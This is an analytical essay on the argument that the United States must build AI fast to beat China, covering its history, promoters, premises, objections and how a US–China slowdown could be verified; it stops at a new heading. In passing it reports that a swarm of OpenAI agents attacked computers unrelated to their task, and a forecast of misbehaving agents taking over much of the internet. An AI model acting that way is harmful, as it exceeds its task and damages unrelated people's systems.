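# Competition with China as a reason to build AI fast, and why it may not persuade the public

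## The argument that America must build AI fast to stay ahead of China

The race argument is that the United States must build artificial intelligence (AI) fast, with few restrictions, because China will otherwise take the lead. American officials use it to defend new data centres or oppose new rules, and technology companies use it to seek permits, contracts or relief from regulation. The argument is about nine years old, and people have used it to defend contradictory policies.

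The fullest official version of this argument is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a long list of federal policies. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They describe "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compare it to the space race. They write that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the standards that everyone else builds on, and will gain in wealth and military strength. The plan therefore recommends removing regulation that hinders private companies, building the power supply that AI needs, and getting allies to buy American. Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) announcement of the plan.

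### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model is a single system that can write, program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, like the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Companies train and run these models on specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, so the argument for building AI fast is also about power supply. The Action Plan says that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and its slogan for the remedy is "Build, Baby, Build!"

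Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, which in this debate mainly means to China. They matter because few countries can make the best chips. Tarun Chhabra, a former technology adviser in Joe Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan together hold a significant advantage in chip-making. The United States can use this advantage only until China learns to make the technology itself.

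Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws, in this case those on AI. Because Congress has passed little AI regulation, much of the legislative activity has moved to the states. OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures by mid-March that year.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. A country can invent something first and still be slow to use it. The Action Plan concedes that America has this problem. It says the bottleneck is slow adoption by large organisations, with healthcare among the slowest, rather than a shortage of good models. It also uses "diffusion" for foreign sales, on the reasoning that allies who adopt American chips, models and software will not come to depend on China's.

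### How the argument developed

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by the AI policy news site Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for some of the think-tank work covered in the article. People disagree about whether Beijing is in fact competing in the way Americans describe.

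Companies almost immediately began using the fear of falling behind China to argue against regulation. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users, the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about how the company handled its users' data. Zuckerberg warned the senators that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

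The military version of the argument came soon after. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. It appealed to prosperity as well as security. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the commission's advice that the country "must act now to field AI systems".

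In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the reasoning was to help American companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and to slow China down in the meantime. AGI is a loose term for a system that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, three ideas about AGI became popular in Washington: that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a lasting advantage. If you believe all three, a lead of a few months could decide the race permanently, and almost any sacrifice to keep that lead looks small.

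Two essays brought this thinking to more readers in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "Situational Awareness" that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in which a group of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian countries could then liberalise and share in the economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance.

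On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and at lower cost. Trump was inaugurated the same day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

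Over the following months the argument became a policy programme. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records both the speech and the House vote. The moratorium never became law. The Action Plan followed in July, and in December Trump signed an executive order to hamper state regulation of AI companies (The Irish Times, 2026).

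By September 2026, the people asking for a slower pace included the heads of the companies in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

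Trump answered the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want to lose the edge over China. Trump then went further on social media. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, that more guardrails could undermine the lead, and that China would gain most from a slowdown (summarised in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

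The administration was more flexible in practice than these remarks suggest. By November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It had also issued an accord encouraging companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, a step Amodei had asked for. Amodei (2026) credits the administration with both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Three policies that come apart

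Advocates use the race argument to support three policies: building faster, regulating less, and denying China chips. The Action Plan has something of each.

To speed up building, its signatories want to exempt many data-centre projects from environmental review, open federal land to them, and keep existing power plants running longer. To cut regulation, they tell federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding AI funding. They would still allow some restrictions, and say Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent" laws. They also include sections on testing AI systems and making them easier to understand. For chips, they call for enforcing the existing controls more strictly and closing loopholes in them.

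Sacks and Amodei show that someone can want America to win without wanting all three, even though the three often appear together.

Sacks wants to build fast and regulate little, but he has argued against a tight chip embargo. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, agrees, calling export controls "misguided" and saying that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". This position fits Sacks's definition of winning, which is that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Each chip sale to a Chinese company adds a little to America's market share, though it would also help China in a race to reach AGI first. Transformer notes that several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close, which removes much of the reason for restricting China's chip supply.

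Amodei sees the same sales as arming an enemy, and has compared the administration's plans to sell advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But he also wants more regulation than Sacks does. Opponents of AI legislation say that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, and in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He proposed using chip controls to give America enough of a lead to have time for safety work. If America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

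The later essays keep this structure. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and in the same piece proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that this asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are in tension but not contradictory. Whether the plan works depends on whether the controls slow China more than the new rules slow America. Sacks replied more bluntly to the September essay that Amodei and the other executives set the pace themselves, so they could slow down whenever they liked.

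Two people can agree that China must not lead in AI and still disagree about whether California should be allowed to pass an AI safety law, or whether Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Supporters of each policy need to make their own case for how it would affect the gap between the two countries.

### Who promotes the argument, and what they stand to gain

OpenAI made this argument in March 2025 in its submission to the White House, which was collecting ideas for the Action Plan. The company tied nearly all of its many requests to China. It argued that state AI laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government should be exempt from those laws. It said permits for power lines took too long, and suggested that new "AI Economic Zones" might get a national security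 waiver from environmental review. It wanted federal agencies to buy AI faster because China had ambitious adoption targets. OpenAI also backed strict chip controls on China and a campaign to sell American AI to nearly everyone else.

AI companies train their models on vast amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. In the document's boldest passage, OpenAI asked the government to protect this practice as fair use. If Chinese developers had unfettered access to such data and American ones did not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was presenting a dispute between a company and the writers whose books it uses as a matter of national security. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document.

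In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that opposes tech regulation and antitrust enforcement, took the argument to the general public with money from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The group launched in 2019 and has a linked foundation that can raise money for advertising without naming every donor. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes several of its commercials, some of which ran during breaks in the 2024 debate between Trump and Biden. In one, Edward, who owns a small coffee company in Seattle, credits AI with helping the business, then complains that "some politicians are creating unnecessary fear about AI that will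 only empower China". In another, "Must Win", uplifting music plays over images of fighter jets and semiconductors. The screen then turns red, and a voice warns of China's "darker vision of AI" over the photograph of the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. The group ran more advertisements on Facebook and television in 2025, while its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

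Other promoters of the argument have more direct interests. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Soon after publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm later helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund for candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic has a stake too, since the chip controls it favours also hold back its Chinese competitors.

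When the Action Plan came out, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) compiled praise for it from companies that expected to benefit. The chip designer Arm welcomed faster data centre construction and more exports.

As early as 2023, AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* described companies and security officials using the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support for large-scale AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, has since used the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the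 word China to anything and you can get it done".

None of this makes the argument false, and many of the people who make it plainly believe it. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff, who were not in the business of selling chips, came back to China. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has kept warning about authoritarian AI while asking for laws that would bind his own company. When Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development", it was repeating an argument he had made for years, both to support regulation and to oppose Chinese access to chips.

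Critics also say that a lead over China means something definite to a defence official or an investor in data centres, but that most people want to know whether AI will raise their electricity bill, take their job, or help them get well when they are ill. Costigan found it "slightly inconceivable" that a coffee seller in Seattle would be so worried about Chinese AI. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties are worrying about farmland, water and power bills as data centres arrive. Barack Obama has urged Democrats to think about AI's economic effects "in very concrete ways", and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has made a related criticism of the race argument. The Action Plan does promise new medicines, affordable power and a higher standard of living. But advocates present these as the rewards of winning, and critics say the public wants to hear about household costs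 and health first, whoever is ahead.

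## The argument's five premises and the objections to each

People who make the race argument rarely spell it out. Written down in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China are racing for the same thing.
2. Whoever leads will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.
4. Speed and light rules are what secure the lead.
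5. The domestic costs and the risks of haste are worth bearing, and no agreement with China could avoid them.

Therefore the United States must build AI fast, with few restrictions.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If China mainly wants to automate its factories, it isn't racing America to AGI. If a lead is worth little, it can't justify much sacrifice. If it makes no difference who leads, there is no reason to hurry. If the lead depends on chips and money, Congress can regulate AI without losing the lead. And if the two governments could slow down together, America could avoid the risks of haste without falling behind. Someone who rejects a premise may still want companies to build AI quickly for other reasons, such as new medicines.

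### What China is racing for

The best evidence that both countries are in the same race is what Chinese leaders say. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a "strategic technology", and urged officials to master high-end chips. In 2018 he had told them to take the lead in core AI technologies. The computer scientist Wen Gao has called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the party's main newspaper. Abiri, who collects these statements, cautions that Chinese leaders deliberate in private, so outsiders have to guess their intentions from speeches and rule changes.

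China's plans differ from its speeches. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI across industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing has not tried to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require.

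Some Chinese companies do want AGI, as the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said. But these companies have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

A defender of the first premise can reply that China's aims may be modest only because it is short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. With more chips, China might well raise its ambitions. That is a fair point about the future, but current evidence shows China competing hard to sell and use AI, with much less sign of a national rush to build AGI.

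Estimates for 2026 of how far China trails the United States in AI depend on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the index's figure as 2.7%, even though private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

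The measured gap depends heavily on the test. Bloomberg's 3% comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. On another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the leading American model scored 65 in November and the leading Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its methods. But two models will always look close on a test that is fairly easy for both. Even on LiveBench, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

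Gaps in months are easier to interpret, but they also depend on the analyst's choice of method. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models every few weeks or months and that two models almost never get the same score. An analyst therefore has to compare the Chinese model with the American one that scores just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results, and each method gives a different number.

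The latest figures suggest that the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November, cites a September estimate that models anyone can download, including many Chinese ones, were three to six months behind, and says the gap could now reach nine months. Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. American labs have also made it harder to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. China seems to be about half a year behind, and the gap is probably a little wider than it was in the summer.

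### What a lead is worth

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it can dominate every rival and stay dominant. In the usual account of how AI could provide one, AI becomes good enough at AI research to help build a better AI, which does the research faster still. The first country to reach this point then improves its AI faster than everyone else, and a lead of a few months grows until no rival can close it. The leader then uses its better AI to improve its weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence gathering.

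The first step is already happening, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. A lead can also last for more ordinary reasons. Rivals may be unable to afford the data centres or buy the chips, and customers who have built their business on one company's AI may find it expensive to switch.

Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. DeepSeek trained a competitive model for a reported $6 million, against roughly $100 million for its American rivals, although its full development cost was probably much higher. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. The American lead on one popular ranking shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. Abiri concludes from figures like these that a country which gives up safety rules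 for speed accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

Epoch AI's record doesn't fit either side very well. The gap has lasted for years, so America's lead isn't as fleeting as Abiri suggests. But China has been reaching each new level of capability only about seven months after America. For that lead to be decisive, something has to happen in those seven months that China can't undo when it catches up. The proposed mechanism is self-improvement. AI is certainly speeding up AI research, but whether it speeds up the leader's research much more than the follower's is unsettled.

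It is also unclear how the last step would work. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, allies and logistics. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

There is also no agreement on how large a lead America needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a visit to Washington during which several people said that America should widen its lead so that it would have room to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that without one, "get ahead first" can be used against regulation forever.

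A rival view is that having the best model matters less than using AI most widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply it to China in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. They argue that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and banks, and that the gains come from fitting it into daily routines. China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. Only about 40% of American and European firms had brought AI into their work when Klaassen and McDonald wrote in January.

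Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Port cranes and welding robots are evidence that China is good at automation, which isn't quite the same as being good at using frontier AI. Qian complains that claims about China often generalize from a few striking examples to the whole country. Klaassen and McDonald also accept that a small technical edge may be decisive in some military uses. Still, diffusion is a serious alternative, and to win that way the American government would have to spend less effort on being first to the next model and more on persuading hospitals and small firms to use existing ones. Klaassen and McDonald think that would take independent testing, protections for workers and other measures to earn people's trust, which is nearly the opposite of the race argument's programme.

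### Who should lead

The case for the third premise starts with China's existing rules, which require public AI services to pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". A country that depended on Chinese models might import those limits with the software. A government with powerful AI could also watch and suppress its own citizens far more thoroughly than it can now. Advocates fear that if such a government led the world in AI, these practices would spread and become very hard to reverse.

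Another premise concerns military power. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he added that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that those years probably matter most. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made a stronger claim, that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

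Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But Bauschard thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that these points imply grave danger for the whole world. Bauschard also asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants it to have. A government that believed it was about to become permanently helpless might do something desperate.

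Abiri objects that developing a technology first doesn't keep it in democratic hands. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and other researchers later showed how cheaply anyone could strip the safety training from a model in the same family. An authoritarian state doesn't have to invent AGI if it can steal or download someone else's and modify it. This is a good argument for better security but a weaker one for going slowly, since a company can guard its models well and still build fast.

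Amodei acknowledges in the January essay that democratic governments could abuse powerful AI too, and he wants new civil liberties laws to prevent it. This doesn't refute the third premise, which only compares two leaders and doesn't require either to be perfect.

A bigger problem is that the race may have more than two possible outcomes. Someone can believe that an American lead is much better than a Chinese one, and that both are much better than AI that nobody controls. Alexandr Wang, who paid for the advertisement telling Trump to win "the AI war", is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If racing makes losing control more likely, a strong preference for American leadership doesn't settle whether to race.

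### Whether light rules keep America ahead

Senator Ted Cruz stated the fourth premise when he announced a 2025 hearing, saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Three worries lie behind this. Companies can't spend the money that goes to compliance on research. Waiting months for a regulator's approval is a serious setback in a field that moves this fast. And if the rules become burdensome enough, founders and investors can move elsewhere.

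Abiri's article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is the most thorough attack on this reasoning. Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that national security is what matters, and asks whether deregulation would deliver it. Abiri argues that it would do so only if three things were true, and that all three are false: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

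On the second point, Abiri mostly relies on evidence from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms can try out new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and the firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, Congress began charging drug companies fees in 1992 to pay for faster reviews, and the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's weakness in technology more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy than on digital regulation.

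These comparisons prove less than Abiri wants them to. Firms that get through a sandbox may have been more promising to begin with. The drug reviews show that a well-funded regulator is faster than a poorly funded one, but a company with no review would be faster still. Abiri also concedes that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The examples do show that how much a rule burdens companies depends on its design, so "regulation slows us down" is too crude a claim to base policy on.

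China is a better test, because it regulates AI itself. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, so the picture of Chinese companies racing ahead with no rules is wrong. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Once the paperwork was standardised, most leading Chinese models passed the assessment in weeks, and by March 2025 officials had registered 346 services.

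But the Baidu case also supports the other side. If American rules delayed every new model by six months, they would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead, while a review lasting a few weeks would use up very little. A rule that delayed training would also reduce the lead more than one that delayed release. Baidu had to wait to release a product, but its engineers could keep working on the next one while they waited.

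Defenders of the race argument reply to Abiri that rules slow only the side that obeys them, much as OpenAI argued about state laws. China does have rules, but many of them are about what a chatbot may say, and Beijing can relax them whenever it likes. It has already softened some, dropping a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China is deliberately lenient to give its companies an edge.

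Abiri's title refers to a cycle in which each government sees the other loosening its rules and takes that as a reason to loosen its own, until neither has the protections it would have chosen by itself. Both may end up exposed to the same dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, without either having gained on the other. The reply is right that domestic law can't restrain a foreign rival, but it doesn't follow that dropping the law makes anyone safer.

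The lead may also not depend much on light regulation. Qian examines the advantages that are supposed to let China catch up and finds that most matter less than people think. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is no use to a lab that can't get advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs have access to Chinese data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web's content, so labs in both countries train on much the same web content.

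Klaassen and McDonald disagree about electricity because they think China's ability to build power plants and data centres quickly may be the West's most serious weakness. They could be right in the long run if China learns to make the chips to fill those data centres. For now, as they accept, chips are the main constraint. Bloomberg's analysts are less sure that export controls can hold China back, because Chinese engineers keep getting better at working with domestic chips. If Qian is right about the next few years, though, America's lead depends mostly on its chips, money and researchers, and a moderate safety law would threaten none of them.

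### Haste, its costs and a deal with Beijing

The fifth premise contains two claims. The first is that the harms of building AI fast are worth accepting, which depends on how much is at stake. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, then higher electricity bills, lost jobs and weaker safety rules matter little by comparison. If a lead brings a moderate advantage for a limited time, someone has to weigh these harms against that advantage.

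The risks of haste are harder to estimate because the worst harms haven't happened yet. Amodei thinks that by some time in 2027 a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Defenders of speed reply that researchers learn to make AI safe by studying the most advanced systems, so slowing the development of those systems would also slow progress on safety.

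Amodei thinks that was a good argument in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He writes that the current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if researchers had another year or two to study them before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

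The other claim is that no agreement with China could avoid these risks. Until recently, the record supported it. American officials have argued that authoritarian rivals would ignore a pause, and Beijing has warned against any framework that might hold back China's progress. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain in 2023, but in Abiri's reading, its only firm commitment was to meet again.

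In September 2026, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Xi visited Trump later that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to tell the other.

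Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent described the aims of the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel. After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". Neither government put the military agreement in writing. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

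The American and Chinese governments can talk about AI and agree on modest steps, but nothing they have announced limits how fast anyone builds it. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September, both rejected the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which called it an attempt to curb China's development and protect an American monopoly.

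This suspicion predates the essay. In June, after Anthropic had suggested that the leading labs might slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. American critics of the company had made much the same complaint.

### What each side would have to verify

Even if both governments came to prefer a mutual slowdown to a race, they might still race. A model by researchers, described in The New Indian Express, includes this situation, in which both sides would rather pause but each fears pausing alone.

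Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 10 if both slow down, 8 if it races while the other slows, 4 if both race, and 0 if it slows while the other races. If *p* is the chance that the other country keeps its promise to slow down, slowing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A country that puts that chance at 60% should race, even though both countries would prefer that both slow down.

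Inspections can make cheating less likely, which raises *p*, and less rewarding, because the honest side finds out early and starts building again. If early detection cuts the value of racing alone from 8 to 6 and raises the value of being cheated from 0 to 3, slowing down makes sense whenever *p* is above one-fifth. But if a government believes that "whoever wins AI wins" and values racing alone at 11, racing is the better choice even when the other side is certain to keep its word. Inspections can then save the deal only if they also make cheating less rewarding. The fifth premise therefore depends heavily on the second, because the more a government believes in a decisive advantage, the less it can trust any agreement.

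The inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. This is probably the easiest part of their job, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make. But Chinese companies have been renting chips in other countries' data centres, so counting the chips inside China wouldn't be enough.

They would also need to know what the chips are doing. EM360Tech explains that a company can train a frontier model in the same data centre, on the same chips, that it uses for ordinary work. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show whether a data centre is answering users' questions or training a more powerful model. The New Indian Express compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance at the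 time.

Research would be the hardest thing to check. A company might find a better training method, or let its AI systems redesign one another, without using an unusual number of chips. The limit that Amodei wants on the speed of AI development is modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but nobody has yet built a way to measure that speed.

Each government would also have its own worries. The Americans would want to know about secret projects run by the Chinese state or military. The Chinese would want to know about models that American labs have built but not released, since a company could stop launching products and keep improving its AI in private. Inspectors would have to work inside the labs to find out. Amodei's plan already involves outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. But Anthropic would be much warier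 of a Chinese evaluator than an American one, because the Chinese evaluator might take the company's methods home, and DeepSeek would have the same concern about an American.

Researchers are working on what an agreement might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the two sides don't trust each other. The limit on training looks much easier to enforce than the ban on research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less certain that slowing down would be worth it, but they want governments to develop verification technology now in case they need it. The full report from the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work,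 recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare for this and to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability.

Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. If America is seven months ahead and can detect cheating within three, it can slow down, discover that China hasn't, and still be ahead. Fist and Khan want to extend the American lead partly for this reason and partly to gain leverage in negotiations. China has no such lead, and it has a reason to refuse any deal that would keep it behind. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will never accept permanent second place, so Washington will need to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides.

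America could also use part of its lead to slow down on its own, as Amodei suggests. This requires no promise from China, but it does require an accurate measure of the lead, and estimates for this autumn range from three months to nine. A government that planned for nine months would lose the lead if it actually had three.

The fifth premise is therefore partly right. The two countries have no agreement that would let them slow down safely, and nobody could fully verify compliance with one today. But the premise is that no agreement could avoid the risks, which is a much stronger claim. The talks so far give some reason to doubt it, and governments have hardly begun trying to reach an agreement.

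### Agreeing with the argument and caring about something else

A voter could believe that China wants to win, that the winner will dominate, that a Chinese victory would be terrible, that regulation would help China and that Beijing would cheat on any deal, and still vote on other issues. Nothing in the argument implies that AI should matter more to this voter than a recent rent increase, or that a candidate's views on data centres should outweigh their views on healthcare.

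This is logically consistent. The race argument is about which AI policy the country should have, and people can hold a firm opinion on that while giving it almost no thought and never voting on it. The fifth premise also concerns the burden on the country as a whole, which some people bear more than others. A farmer may agree that America needs more data centres and still oppose the one planned next door.

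## Whether Americans want their country to lead in AI

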